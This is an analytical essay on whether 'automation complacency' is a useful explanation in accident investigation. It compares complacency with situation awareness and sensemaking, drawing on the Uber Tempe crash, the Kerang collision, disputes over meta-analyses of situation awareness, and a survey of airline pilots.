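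Drivers may view their own responsibility differently from the people who judge them. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, cite earlier findings that people feel less in control of an action as automation increases, and that those who feel they did not cause something are less ready to accept moral responsibility for it. The law meanwhile holds the driver responsible throughout. In their own simulator study, 24 drivers, given no warning, had to stop a partly automated car from steering into a motorcycle. The drivers commented that they felt less in control when the car resisted their steering. This bears on fault because people usually blame someone less for an outcome that person had less power to prevent.

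### The Tempe crash

The 2018 death in Tempe seems to be a counterexample, because investigators used "automation complacency" to criticize Uber. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was walking a bicycle across a street at night when an Uber test car struck her at 39 mph. The car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the European Transport Safety Council's summary of the findings, *"Inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash*. A car at that speed covers about 320 feet in that time. But the system did not brake, and the operator was looking at her phone.

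Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reported that Robert Sumwalt, then the chairman of the NTSB, called the collision the "last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. But the board voted 3–0 to name the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, and listed Uber's failings only as contributing factors.

The full report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also connects the term with the operator herself. One finding describes her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. An effect that is typical of people who do a certain job is little evidence of the character of any one of them, and Uber should have expected it. The company had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one, which left nobody to notice when the remaining operator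 looked away.

A general hazard is easily confused with one person's failing. In its published summary, the NTSB faulted Uber for not addressing "operators' automation complacency", in the plural. In written testimony for the US Senate's commerce committee, the NTSB changed this to "the operator's automation complacency". The change may have been only an editing slip, but it turned a risk that Uber should have managed into a flaw in one woman.

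The human factors consultant who runs the website Visual Expert finds the NTSB's conclusions "highly surprising" for a different reason. The NTSB accepted research showing that people become less vigilant after even short periods of monitoring a highly automated car, so the consultant sees little sense in naming the operator's inattention as the probable cause and the company's decisions as mere contributions. The criticism has some force, but the research better explains why an operator watching the road might react slowly than why this operator looked at a phone when Uber's rules forbade it.

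In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The NTSB had divided responsibility among the company, the operator, the pedestrian and the state, but only the operator faced prosecution, which is close to what Elish's theory predicts.

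The two offences also involve different faults. Under Arizona law, a criminally negligent person fails to notice a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, which resembles Kawall's complacency. Endangerment requires recklessness, which means knowing about the risk and disregarding it, and someone who does that is not complacent in Kawall's sense. A plea bargain is poor evidence of what anyone was thinking, but the case shows that a court can decide whether an operator was at fault without deciding whether she was complacent.

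In its recent work on BlueCruise, the NTSB similarly used "overreliance" in its finding about the San Antonio driver and "automation complacency" in its letter to the regulator. In both investigations the term helped the NTSB argue for changes by companies or regulators, but the agency still found fault with the person in the driver's seat.

### Whether an explanation is an excuse

A complete explanation of a lapse can leave open whether the person was to blame, though Dekker sometimes writes as if investigators must choose between explaining what people did and judging them. Even if investigators could show exactly how hours of uneventful driving led the Tempe operator to pick up her phone, they would still have to ask whether she knew the rule against it, could have followed it with reasonable effort, and could have asked for a break. The explanation would help them answer these questions,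 and the answers might reduce her share of the blame or leave it unchanged.

The principle of local rationality cannot settle the matter either. The *Field Guide* tells investigators that they "have to assume" that people were doing reasonable things in their circumstances. This is good advice because it keeps investigators looking for reasons after they have found a mistake. But they cannot count something they assumed from the start as a finding. Almost anything a person does makes some sense to them at the time, including things they later admit were wrong.

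The principle also applies to managers. Uber's executives had deadlines and competitors, and putting one operator in each car presumably made sense to them. If making sense at the time were an excuse, it would excuse them as well as the operator, and nobody would be responsible for Herzberg's death. Dekker's criticism of organisations holds only if people can sometimes be responsible for a decision even when we understand why they made it.

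## The same objections to "situation awareness"

Critics have raised most of the same objections to situation awareness. Its defenders have answered them at much greater length than anyone has for complacency, and have spent decades working out how to measure situation awareness. Comparing the two can therefore help separate the problems of psychological constructs in general from those specific to complacency.

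### Three levels and a frozen simulator

In 1995 Mica Endsley, an American engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, published the most widely used model of situation awareness. It has three levels. At the first, operators perceive the relevant things around them. A pilot, for example, reads 2,000 feet on the altimeter. At the second, they understand what those things mean for what they are trying to do. The pilot realises that 2,000 feet is too low for an aircraft still ten miles from the runway. At the third, they anticipate what will happen next. The pilot foresees that the aircraft will hit the hill ahead within a minute unless it climbs.

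The model separates awareness from decisions and actions. A pilot can understand the situation perfectly and still choose badly, or misunderstand it and get a good result by luck. Endsley therefore claims only that better awareness makes good performance more likely. Wickens (2015), who co-wrote the 2008 reply to Dekker and Hollnagel, also noted this separation in a commentary that strongly endorsed the construct.

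Endsley measures situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. People carry out a task in a simulator. At moments they cannot predict, the experimenter freezes the simulation, hides the displays and asks questions. A driver might have to say how many cars are nearby, which of them is the greatest hazard and where it will be in five seconds. These questions cover the three levels in turn. The experimenter marks the answers against the true state of the simulation. Since the questions come before the drive has ended well or badly, the score does not depend on the outcome.

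Other methods avoid the freeze. In one, the experimenter asks questions while the simulation keeps running and the displays stay visible, and records how long each answer takes. In another, people rate their own awareness afterwards. Endsley found in a 2020 review that these self-ratings mostly had little connection with SAGAT scores, and she argued that people were rating their confidence rather than their awareness.

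Researchers can't freeze a real flight, so Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of awareness in brain activity, which instruments can record without interrupting the task. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, which Endsley co-wrote, they measured the brain's electrical activity in 29 people and its blood oxygen in 24.

Hiding the displays can also lower the score of a pilot who sensibly doesn't bother to remember the fuel figure because they know where to find it. In a 2021 review, Endsley found no link between SAGAT scores and working memory, so people with good memories don't seem to have an unfair advantage. But this doesn't show that a good operator would always remember the answers.

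### Critics on definition, cause and hindsight

Nadine Sarter and David Woods called situation awareness "a critical but ill-defined phenomenon" in the title of a 1991 paper. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance*, a paper on measurement and training, quotes their complaint that the phrase had become ubiquitous although "a commonly accepted definition is still missing". It also cites a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps that found that a lack of situation awareness was the leading cause. It is hard to know what those mishaps had in common unless the reviewers set their own definition.

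Sarter and Woods still thought situation awareness was worth studying. They wanted researchers to stage complex simulated flights and find out how quickly and accurately pilots could retrieve and combine information as events unfolded, with less intrusive questioning. *State-of-Science*, a much later review, reports that situation awareness, workload, trust and safety all still lack universally accepted definitions. Researchers can work without a shared definition as long as each study states its own and nobody pools studies that measured different things. Investigators who use the phrase "situation awareness" without defining it cannot defend its use on these grounds.

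In *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995), John Flach accepted the term as a description of a phenomenon, because it prompts researchers to ask how the design of a cockpit or control room leads to good or bad performance. But he warned against treating awareness as an object inside the operator that causes what happens. Used that way, he wrote, it becomes a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer", and researchers stop looking for the real one. One example of what he feared is the circular argument that complacency explains the loss of awareness and that the loss of awareness proves complacency.

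Charles Billings, a NASA specialist in aviation medicine, made the point more bluntly at an early conference on the subject. As Dekker remembers it, Billings said that situation awareness was a construct and that constructs could not cause anything. This is true of concepts but not of the things they refer to. Fatigue is a concept, for example, but a driver's actual tiredness can cause a crash. If "lost awareness" refers to something definite, such as a pilot's false belief about the altitude, that belief can cause a crash too. Billings's objection applies when nobody has said what the pilot believed.

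In his 2015 paper on the dangers of the term, Dekker objected that investigators who say an operator lost awareness are comparing what the operator knew then with what they themselves know now. He imagined a lawyer at a trial asking a doctor whether they knew that a certain combination of drugs had harmed the patient eighteen years earlier, in another state. The doctor did not know that or countless other facts about the patient, and the lawyer asks about this one only because the patient died.

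That objection is much weaker against SAGAT, because the experimenter writes the questions in advance and puts them to everyone, including people who go on to perform well. But someone still has to decide which facts an operator ought to know. According to the 2008 reply, awareness can be checked against a "ground truth". Dekker and his colleague Roel van Winsen consider this a relic of seventeenth-century philosophy, in which the mind is a mirror of the world. But the simulator has a definite number of cars behind the driver, so a driver's answer about how many there are can be checked. Which car is the greatest hazard is more debatable, because the answer depends partly on what the driver intends to do. The objection therefore has some force against questions about the second and third levels and almost none against questions about the first.

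### Endsley's reply and the awareness of systems

In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley argued that her critics had misread her model. Some had described it as static, with information entering the operator's head and going through a fixed series of steps. She pointed out that the model includes a feedback loop, in which operators act on their surroundings and look for more information. Wickens agreed with her list of fallacies. In a commentary on her paper, Flach traced the dispute to an older division in cognitive science between those who treat the mind and the world as separate systems and those who treat the mind as a means of adapting to what situations demand.

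Endsley's corrections matter to anyone who wants to use her model, but they do not address Flach's 1995 warning against citing lost awareness as a cause. An investigator who understands the model correctly can still do this.

Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Neville Stanton accept most of Dekker's criticism but want to keep the term. They hold that awareness belongs to a whole system of people and equipment, whose members pass information to one another. *Is situation awareness all in the mind* distinguishes three views. Psychologists place awareness in people's minds, engineers in the objects people use, and systems researchers in the system as a whole. On the systems view, Dekker's doctor could tell the court that the facts about the drugs were known somewhere in the health system but never reached the operating theatre.

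Salmon, Walker and Stanton apply this to a collision near Kerang, Australia, in 2007, when a lorry hit a passenger train at a level crossing and killed 11 people on the train. The official investigators found no fault with the train, the road or the warning lights, and could not determine why the lorry driver had failed to respond in time. Prosecutors charged him with culpable driving, and a jury acquitted him. Salmon and his colleagues found that nobody had passed on reports of earlier near misses at the crossing. The official risk assessment had not rated it as dangerous enough to get barriers soon, and features of the site hid the approaching train. The driver had taken the same route once a week for seven years without meeting a train there. They concluded that the system, rather than the driver, had lost awareness.

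Their findings are useful because each one points to something the railway could change. Their conclusion adds much less. They explain the system's loss of awareness by saying that awareness is emergent, meaning that it arises from the interaction of the system's parts. But that was equally true of the crossing on days without a fatal accident, so it doesn't explain why awareness was lost on this one.

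Endsley objected that displays and computers are not aware of anything. She also thought that, on this view, a system would count as sufficiently aware whenever it contained the necessary fact somewhere. Salmon and his colleagues can reply that the fact has to reach the person who needs it. But researchers would then have to find out what that person knew, which Endsley's method was designed to measure.

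Attributing the loss of situation awareness to the system instead of the driver also decides who was at fault by choosing a definition, and the jury acquitted the driver without using one.

### Why the two reviews disagree about prediction

Researchers can defend a construct by showing that it predicts something, as de Winter proposed in 2014. Endsley published the most favourable evidence in a review of 243 studies, which appeared online before its print publication in 2021. According to *Human factors and ergonomics*, which she wrote with Farzan Sasangohar, objective measures of awareness predicted performance in 89% of studies, with a mean correlation of .46. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues re-examined 38 of the 46 papers that supplied her evidence on prediction and obtained a mean correlation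 of only .29.

The gap comes mainly from which correlations each team averaged. Most of the papers reported several, because the experimenters had measured awareness or performance in more than one way. Bakdash and colleagues averaged all 241 that the papers reported in detail. Endsley averaged only those that were positive and either statistically significant or close to it, which excluded just over half of the 241.

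The median study had 24 participants. At that size, a positive correlation has to reach about .34 to be significant by the test Endsley used, or about .27 to be close enough to significance for her to include it. If such a study found correlations of .20 and .50, only the .50 would enter the average. An average of correlations that all had to exceed about .27 cannot be small, whatever the true relationship. In the reanalysis, 222 of the 241 correlations were below .46.

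The figure of 89% has a similar weakness. A paper earned full marks for prediction if at least one of its correlations was significant, even if nine others were not. Suppose the true correlation is .29. Bakdash and colleagues calculate that a study of 24 people then has a 41% chance of finding any given correlation significant. The median paper reported three, and the chance that at least one of three is significant is 1 − 0.59³, or about 79%. Endsley also gave half marks for near misses, which would bring the average score to roughly 85%. Her 89% is therefore close to what a correlation of .29 would produce. (The calculation treats the three results as independent, which results from the same people rarely are.)

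Endsley's figure is still evidence of a link between awareness and performance. If there were no link, only about 14% of papers with three correlations should have earned full marks. Unless researchers left an enormous number of failures unpublished, the link is real and the dispute is about its size.

Endsley left results out on the grounds that not all awareness is relevant to all performance, and she and Sasangohar repeat this objection to Bakdash's work. The principle is sensible, since knowing the fuel level should not help a pilot hold a heading. A researcher could apply it fairly by listing which measures of awareness are relevant to which measures of performance before seeing the correlations. Endsley instead treated statistical significance as the sign of relevance, so she excluded results because they counted against her hypothesis. A study of complacency would have the same fault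 if its author decided afterwards which missed failures were due to complacency.

The reanalysis has limits too. Bakdash and colleagues used only papers from Endsley's list. They also found 139 results that researchers had not reported in detail, usually mentioning only that they weren't significant. Including these would probably have lowered the average below .29.

Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) then published a full meta-analysis based on a systematic search. The last column of the table converts each correlation into a prediction, assuming scores follow a bell curve. For comparison, guessing would give a value of 50.

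| Review | Results averaged | Mean correlation | People with above-median performance, per 100 with above-median awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley's 2021 review | Significant or nearly significant results only | .46 | 65 |
| Bakdash and colleagues | All 241 results reported in 38 of the same papers | .29 | 59 |
| Bakdash | 678 results from 77 papers | .26 | 58 |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. In the full meta-analysis, the plausible range for an individual result ran from −.15 to .60, so awareness may be a good predictor in one study and useless in another. This fits Endsley's view that some kinds of awareness matter for some kinds of performance. But the earlier reanalysis weakens that support, because it found more variation between papers than within them. If the variation arose mainly because researchers had correlated measures of awareness and performance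 indiscriminately, results within a single paper should also have differed widely.

More recent evidence has not supported the higher estimate. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 265 results from 87 studies and found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. None of these correlations shows that raising awareness improves performance, and Bakdash's team warned that training or displays that improve awareness may have little effect on how well people do the job.

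### The exchange of 2024 and 2025

In 2024, De Winter and Eisma cited the weaker correlations as part of their case that human factors research was losing credibility. They named complacency among the field's doubtful terms but concentrated on workload and situation awareness, its best-known constructs. They saw no problem with checking whether an operator understands what is going on, but objected to researchers who turn the scores from such checks into a construct and then treat it as a psychological entity that is more coherent and predictive than the scores are.

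Endsley and Sasangohar accused them of cherry-picking, saying that they cite Bakdash but "completely ignore" Endsley's own review. The accusation is hard to sustain, because one of the two cited papers by Bakdash is about that review and explains why its figures are too high. Endsley and Sasangohar responded to that paper only with the argument about relevance, and did not defend averaging only the significant results.

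In their rejoinder in *Ergonomics and human factors*, de Winter and Eisma (2025) conceded that measures of awareness predict performance. They accepted .26 as the typical correlation and thought it might approach .50 under ideal conditions, such as many repeated trials, but they denied that this makes the construct valid. People's ratings of almost anything about themselves, including confidence and workload, tend to correlate with performance at between .2 and .5. A correlation of .26 therefore does not show that researchers have found anything distinct from being distracted or forgetful.

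They also observed that a single question asking people to rate their own awareness seems to predict performance about as well as SAGAT does. This is awkward for Endsley, who found that self-ratings and SAGAT scores mostly do not agree. If both predict performance but don't agree with each other, they probably measure different things, and at most one of those is awareness in her sense.

A study could test whether awareness is distinct by measuring awareness, distraction and forgetfulness in the same people, each by several methods. If awareness is distinct, different measures of it should agree with one another better than with measures of distraction. Complacency has already done badly on part of this test, because scores on the questionnaire in Prinzel's experiment correlated closely with everyday mental slips.

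The two sides also disagreed about whether automation has the effects that these constructs lead people to expect. De Winter and Eisma wrote in 2024 that researchers had spent decades calling complacency and lost awareness inevitable, while Tesla went on selling partly automated cars with no sign of a significant rise in fatal accidents. They cited one study in which some drivers felt more attentive with Tesla's Autopilot, and another in which drivers could still respond to difficult situations. Endsley and Sasangohar replied by citing recalls and documented deaths, and added that US law does not make carmakers publish the detailed data needed for a fair comparison with manual driving. Without those data, the lack of a visible rise in deaths is weak evidence for either side, but the driver studies do count against the claim that complacency and lost awareness are inevitable.

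De Winter and Eisma think AI may let researchers predict performance without any explanatory constructs. To demonstrate this, they had a language model rate pictures of nine instrument dials from a 1949 experiment on statements about their design. The ratings correlated strongly with how often 176 people had misread the dials and how long each reading had taken. A designer could use such a prediction to reject a bad dial. But it would not explain why a particular pilot misread one, and investigators use words like "complacency" because they want that explanation.

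### How the two concepts compare

Many accidents fit either label. After the collision at Kerang, an investigator could have said that the lorry driver had lost awareness of the crossing, or that seven years without a train had made him complacent.

| Point of comparison | Situation awareness | Complacency |
|---|---|---|
| Circular use after accidents | Common, with the miss as the evidence of lost awareness | Common, with the miss as the evidence of complacency |
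| A measure independent of the outcome | Answers to questions during a simulation | Looking rate or a questionnaire, though some studies only count misses |
| A standard of correctness | The true state of the simulation | A benchmark for how often to check, which is harder to justify |
| Moral tone | Mostly neutral | Reproachful |
| Use in blame | Cited against operators after accidents | Cited against operators, and sometimes against employers |

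The objection that the term only renames the failure applies more strongly to situation awareness than to complacency. To miss a failure is to not perceive it in time, and perception is the first level of Endsley's model. "The pilot missed the warning because he lost situation awareness" can therefore mean only that he did not notice the warning because he did not notice it. A finding of complacency at least rules out a few possibilities, such as a blank display, whereas a finding of lost awareness rules out none of them, since a pilot with a blank display is also unaware of the altitude.

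Endsley's three levels partly make up for this. If an investigator specifies that the pilot read the altimeter correctly but did not realise that the figure was too low, that rules out a blank display, a failure to look at it and a lapse of vigilance. Dekker and Hollnagel asked for this kind of decomposition, with separate questions for each part. Complacency has no comparable set of parts in general use.

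Complacency is also measured less well than situation awareness, at least in the laboratory. A SAGAT score has known weaknesses, but it is clearly different from a count of missed failures, which is often the only measure complacency researchers have had. The questionnaires that might have replaced that count predict behaviour poorly.

After a real accident the positions are partly reversed, because investigators who have gaze data are better placed to justify a carefully defined verdict of complacency than a verdict of lost awareness. In San Antonio, nobody could stop the drive to ask the driver about the road ahead, so what the driver knew has to be inferred. But a camera recorded where the driver was looking in the last five seconds. If complacency means looking too rarely, a longer recording would be direct evidence about it, while the driver's awareness would remain as hard to establish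 as before.

Measuring complacency would still require a standard for how much monitoring is enough, and this is the concept's greatest difficulty. How often a driver should look at the road depends on the traffic, the speed, the reliability of the car and the consequences of neglecting everything else. Two careful researchers could disagree about it without either being mistaken. Situation awareness has a milder version of this problem, because someone has to choose the questions. But once the questions about perception are chosen, researchers can check the answers against the simulation, so someone who says 3,000 feet when the simulated altitude is 2,000 is wrong.

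"Situation awareness" sounds less like blame than "complacency" does, because people can lose awareness through no fault of their own and the term does not suggest smugness or idleness. But the difference is easy to exaggerate. Dekker and van Winsen report that pilots now describe good pilots as situationally aware, and Dekker has described a US vice admiral saying that a fighter pilot killed in a crash should have exercised more situation awareness. The vice admiral used a neutral term for what somebody knows to name a duty the pilot had failed to meet.

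The term "situation awareness" can also be used as an accusation in court. In 2013 a Canadian jury convicted Karl Lilgert of criminal negligence causing death. He was the officer navigating a ferry that struck an island and sank in 2006, killing two passengers. Dekker and van Winsen write that the prosecution successfully argued that he had neglected his duty to maintain situation awareness, and that without the researchers' concept he would surely not be in jail "under this charge". The case supports their view that a neutral term can be used to accuse someone. But their claim about the charge goes too far, because criminal negligence was an offence in Canada long before anyone published a model of situation awareness, and prosecutors could have argued simply that he had failed to keep watch.

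Replacing "complacency" with "loss of situation awareness" in accident reports would therefore remove an insult without adding an explanation. The methods used to study situation awareness are more useful than the term. An experimenter could freeze a simulation shortly after the automation fails, ask operators what the automation is doing, and compare their answers with a recording of where they had looked. Some would answer wrongly because they had not checked the display for minutes. Others would have looked at the display but misunderstood it, and it would be unreasonable to call them complacent.

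## Complacency and sensemaking compared in a survey of airline pilots

An automation surprise happens when an aircraft's automation does something the crew did not expect. Hurts and de Boer (2016), in *Automation surprise looked at from a Demands-Resources Perspective*, quote a definition by Dekker that excludes actions the crew has just asked for. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, include cases where the automation raises an alert, moves the controls or disconnects. Landman (2017) distinguishes surprise from startle, a bodily reaction to something intense or threatening, and points out that a slow development can surprise people without startling them.

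One Dutch pilot gave a mild example. If a crew programs a new approach into the flight computer while already flying one, the aircraft may turn back towards the start of the new approach. The pilot knew why this happens but was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

In a surprise, unlike a miss, somebody has noticed the problem, but the automation may have been doing the wrong thing for several minutes by then. Researchers disagree about why crews don't notice sooner. Crews may have got out of the habit of checking, or they may check but see what fits their existing beliefs. Robert de Boer, of the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, and Sidney Dekker tried to decide between these explanations by surveying airline pilots. In *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), they reported that the second explanation fitted the pilots' answers better.

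### The 2010 model of complacency

The first account comes from Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, which combined complacency with automation bias, the habit of accepting an automated aid's output instead of looking for information oneself. Their model has five steps:

1. An operator has a certain "complacency potential" towards a system, which depends on the person, the situation and the automation.
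2. This potential biases the operator's attention, so that they check too little or give too little weight to information that contradicts the automation. They may do this knowingly or without realising it.
3. The operator loses awareness of what the system is doing.
4. If nothing goes wrong, the operator has no sign that checking less was a mistake, and the complacency potential grows. The process resembles what psychologists call "learned carelessness".
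5. If the automation visibly fails, the operator's trust may drop considerably, even after a single failure.

The fourth step is the most distinctive. A safe landing after a skipped cross-check is poor evidence that the pilot can skip the next one, even though it seems to show that the check was unnecessary. The check could have made a difference only if something had failed.

### Sensemaking in the cockpit

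Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) give the rival account in *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*. They interviewed 20 airline pilots, who had flown nearly 11,000 hours on average, and collected 48 cases of surprise. They explain these cases by the pilots' "frames". A frame is a person's current understanding of a situation, which links observations and creates expectations about what will happen next.

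Expectations guide where pilots look, and observations that fit the frame reinforce it. When pilots notice something that doesn't fit, they are surprised. They can explain the observation away and keep the frame, extend the frame to cover it, compare other explanations, or switch to a new frame. If time is short, they may stop trying to understand the problem and fly the aircraft by hand.

In one case, a fuel imbalance warning appeared while the captain was out of the cockpit. The first officer saw a 600 kg difference between the wing tanks and concluded that fuel was leaking, and the captain agreed when he returned. They worked through the fuel leak checklist, which included items meant to rule out other causes, and shut down a healthy engine. Neither noticed that one tank still held as much fuel as before take-off. The real fault was a damaged cross-feed valve. The pilots were working hard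 on the problem, so it would be odd to say they had stopped monitoring, but they looked mainly for evidence of the leak they already believed in.

Another case fits both accounts. A crew forgot to switch on the second autopilot before landing. When they broke off the approach, the first autopilot disconnected, as it was designed to do. The aircraft still pitched up at first, as it would have under autopilot, because the autopilot had trimmed it nose-up. A sensemaking researcher would say the aircraft's movement confirmed the crew's mistaken frame. A complacency researcher could reply that the crew should have checked whether the autopilot was on. Both could be right, because people have less reason to check something when everything else is as they expect.

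Rankin and colleagues treated the pilots' stories as approximate and used them to form hypotheses. They did not try to show how common any pattern was.

### What the pilots were asked and how they answered

The 200 pilots who completed the 20-question survey were recruited through the Dutch airline pilots' union, pilots' websites and pre-flight briefings. Just over half were captains and 96% were men. Their median age was 38, and their median experience was 7,500 flying hours. They answered questions about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 of them reported such an event.

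Surprises were fairly common and usually harmless. In *Automation surprise*, the main report on the survey, De Boer and Hurts (2017) estimated that each pilot had about three a year. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one damaged an aircraft.

De Boer and Dekker then used some of the answers to compare the two accounts. The table gives the predictions as they derived them.

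| Topic | Complacency model | Sensemaking account | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after the surprise | Falls considerably | Need not fall | 59% reported no change, and 9% reported a drop in the upper half of the scale |
| Who or what discovered it | An alert or the other pilot | Often the pilot, without any prompt | 89% themselves, 7% an alerting system, 5% the other pilot |
| Main cause | Too much trust and poor situation awareness | Too little knowledge of the automation | 63% cited a system malfunction, far more than any other cause |

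They concluded that the sensemaking account fitted the data on all three points. They supported the results on trust and discovery with statistical tests, but those tests showed only that the pilots had not spread their answers evenly across the options. Neither account predicts an even spread. If the answers about trust had been reversed, so that 106 of the 180 pilots reported the greatest possible loss of trust instead of none, the test would have given the same result.

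### Trust and discovery

Parasuraman and Manzey wrote that a single failure "may" reduce trust considerably, which allows for cases where it doesn't. Their prediction also concerns evidence that the automation is unreliable, and many surprises provide no such evidence. The pilot whose aircraft turned back towards the start of an approach understood why, and had no reason to trust it less.

Even a real fault might not have changed an experienced pilot's opinion much. The median pilot flew 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is about one in every 110 flights. A pilot who had flown at that rate for ten years would already have had about thirty surprises. One more would be roughly what they expected, and would hardly change their trust if they had been updating it sensibly all along.

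The prediction about discovery is even harder to derive from the 2010 model. If complacency grows until something contradicts it, the contradiction could come from an alert or a colleague, but it could also come from the pilot's own glance at a display. The sensemaking account doesn't imply that alerts are unimportant, either. Rankin and colleagues report that most of the cases they describe in detail involved clear signs such as visual or audible warnings.

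The 89% figure is also suspicious because airliners have two pilots. Whenever one pilot spots a problem and points it out, the other is surprised by something a colleague discovered. If pilots were equally likely to remember and report both kinds of event, about as many should have credited a colleague as themselves. Instead, about 18 times as many credited themselves as credited a colleague.

Sometimes both pilots notice at once, which would explain part of the gap. The wording of the question probably explains more, because people are more likely to exclaim "What is it doing now?" at something they spotted themselves. Pilots may also take credit in retrospect. De Boer and Dekker called this possibility "slightly far-fetched", but the lopsided ratio makes it more plausible.

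A more basic problem is that the survey could only collect deviations that somebody had noticed, while complacency is supposed to explain the ones people miss. A pilot who never checked anything would have few surprises to report until something went badly wrong. This also makes it hard to interpret de Boer and Hurts's finding that less experienced pilots had more surprises. Experienced pilots may understand the automation better, as the sensemaking account suggests, or they may check it less and so notice fewer discrepancies.

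### What the pilots gave as causes

The 180 pilots could each choose several causes for their last surprise, and they gave 315 in total. The paper reports that only 12% mentioned too much trust or complacency, against 19% who mentioned a lack of knowledge about aircraft systems. These percentages seem to have different bases. Thirty-eight pilots mentioned trust or complacency, which is 12% of the 315 causes but 21% of the 180 pilots.

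The 63% for malfunction must be a share of surprises, since 63% of the reasons would be 198, more than the number of pilots who answered. The figures for wrong manual input and lack of knowledge are probably shares of surprises too. If they were shares of reasons, the five causes that the paper reports would leave only about three of the 315 reasons for the other five options on the form. The next table assumes they are shares of surprises and puts every cause on the same base. Its last column gives the pilots' average ratings of how often each cause contributes to surprises in general, from 1 (never) to 6 (very often).

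| Cause | Share of the 180 surprises | Average rating for surprises in general |
|---|---|---|
| System malfunction | 63% | Not stated |
| Wrong manual input | 24% | 3.4 |
| Too much trust or complacency | 21% | 2.9 |
| Lack of knowledge about aircraft systems | 19% | 3.1 |
| Lack of situation awareness | 14% | 2.6 |

On this reading, pilots blamed complacency for their last surprise slightly more often than they blamed lack of knowledge. Lack of knowledge scored higher in the ratings for surprises in general, but only by 0.2 points. Pilots may also be more willing to admit to not knowing something than to being complacent, and they could not report a lapse of attention they hadn't noticed.

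The sensemaking account therefore explains the causes better than complacency does only if the malfunctions count as evidence for it. De Boer and Dekker count them this way because they think pilots who report a "malfunction" have usually misunderstood a system that was working as designed. They argue that certified aircraft systems are so reliable that real faults and design errors are less likely explanations.

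That argument doesn't account for how the survey selected events. Malfunctions are rare among flights, but so are surprises, and a malfunction could easily cause one, so the rate of faults in ordinary flights is little guide to the rate among surprises. The reinterpretation still has some support. Rankin and colleagues cite a US government report in which insufficient knowledge of the automation was a factor in more than a third of the accidents and serious incidents examined. They also cite evidence that automation often worked as designed in accidents to which it contributed. But establishing how many of the 63% were misunderstandings would require a description of each surprise and, ideally, the aircraft's maintenance records.

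The explanation is also close to circular. An automation surprise is by definition a mismatch between what the automation did and what the pilot expected. If the only evidence that a pilot had what the paper calls a "buggy" mental model is that the automation surprised them, then the faulty model is just another name for the surprise, as "complacency" can be for a miss. A reader equated the two in much the same way in reply to *Questionnaire 'human interaction on the flight deck'* (Fly-Over, 2013), a post on a pilots' forum that appears to have recruited people for this survey. The reader wrote that a surprise was only an emotion felt when a situation was not as expected, and glossed this as "incorrect mental model". The reader also asked whether hindsight would bias the pilots' memories.

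Researchers could avoid this circular reasoning by first testing pilots' knowledge of the automation and then checking whether those who knew less were surprised by it more often. The survey did not do this.

### Whether either account could have lost

One limitation was that pilots had to remember how their latest surprise had changed their trust. At three surprises a year, it would on average have happened about four months earlier. The paper acknowledges this kind of problem, and also that volunteers may differ from other pilots.

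De Boer and Dekker derived the predictions when the survey answers were already available. The forum post dates from November 2013, nearly three years before the paper on sensemaking appeared. The survey's designers wanted to know how common surprises were and what contributed to them, so they did not write the questions to separate these two accounts. Researchers can honestly derive predictions after the fact, but it is then easy to settle on the reading of a theory that happens to fit the data.

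Dekker also had a stake in the result. The paper cites his 2004 article with Hollnagel for the view that terms such as complacency "have no explanatory power and ultimately only blame the operator". According to the paper, de Boer conceived the study and supervised the analysis, and he and Dekker wrote it up. In a later talk, *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (2019), Dekker applied the sensemaking account to an accident and contrasted it with "focusing on suboptimal human performance". A defender of the 2010 model would probably have derived different predictions from it, though this doesn't make the data wrong.

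It is hard to name a survey answer that would have refuted the sensemaking account. If every pilot had lost trust, its supporters could have called distrust part of the new frame. If alerts had revealed most surprises, they could have pointed to the warnings in the original interviews. Under this account, a pilot who notices a contradiction may question the frame or preserve it, so either response fits until somebody specifies when each will happen.

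The 2010 model is nearly as flexible. De Boer and Dekker point out that it can cover cases in which pilots look at a display without taking in what it shows, by treating them as a special kind of attentional bias. Hurts and de Boer cite some studies that link complacent behaviour to high workload and others that link it to low workload. A model that lists "the situation" among its causes fits either result unless it specifies which situations increase complacency and which reduce it.

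A simulator study could test both accounts by recording where pilots looked before each surprise and measuring beforehand how well they understood the automation. If surprises came late because pilots had checked the relevant display less and less during a long run without failures, the results would support the complacency model. They would support the sensemaking account if pilots had checked the display as often as ever but misread it, particularly when their knowledge was poor. Each account might also explain different types of surprise, since both processes could occur in the same cockpit.

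### The disputed term in the 2010 model

The two middle steps of Parasuraman and Manzey's model, attention and feedback, largely answer the objection that "complacency" only renames a miss. Researchers can record attention with an eye tracker and vary feedback by changing how long the automation works before it fails, so a study could find that either step doesn't happen. Dekker and Hollnagel had asked for smaller, observable parts like these in 2004.

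The disputed word still appears at the beginning, in "complacency potential". If that potential is inferred from how little a pilot checks, the argument becomes circular again. Questionnaires might measure it separately, but they have predicted behaviour poorly.

In the model, complacency potential itself depends on conditions including the operator's workload, the automation's reliability and the feedback so far. A researcher could leave it out and connect those conditions directly to attention. Operators would then check less the longer the automation went without a visible failure, and most of the model's predictions would be unchanged. To justify keeping the term, its defenders would need to show that it predicts something the conditions do not, for example that people who seldom check one system also seldom check an unfamiliar one with a different record.

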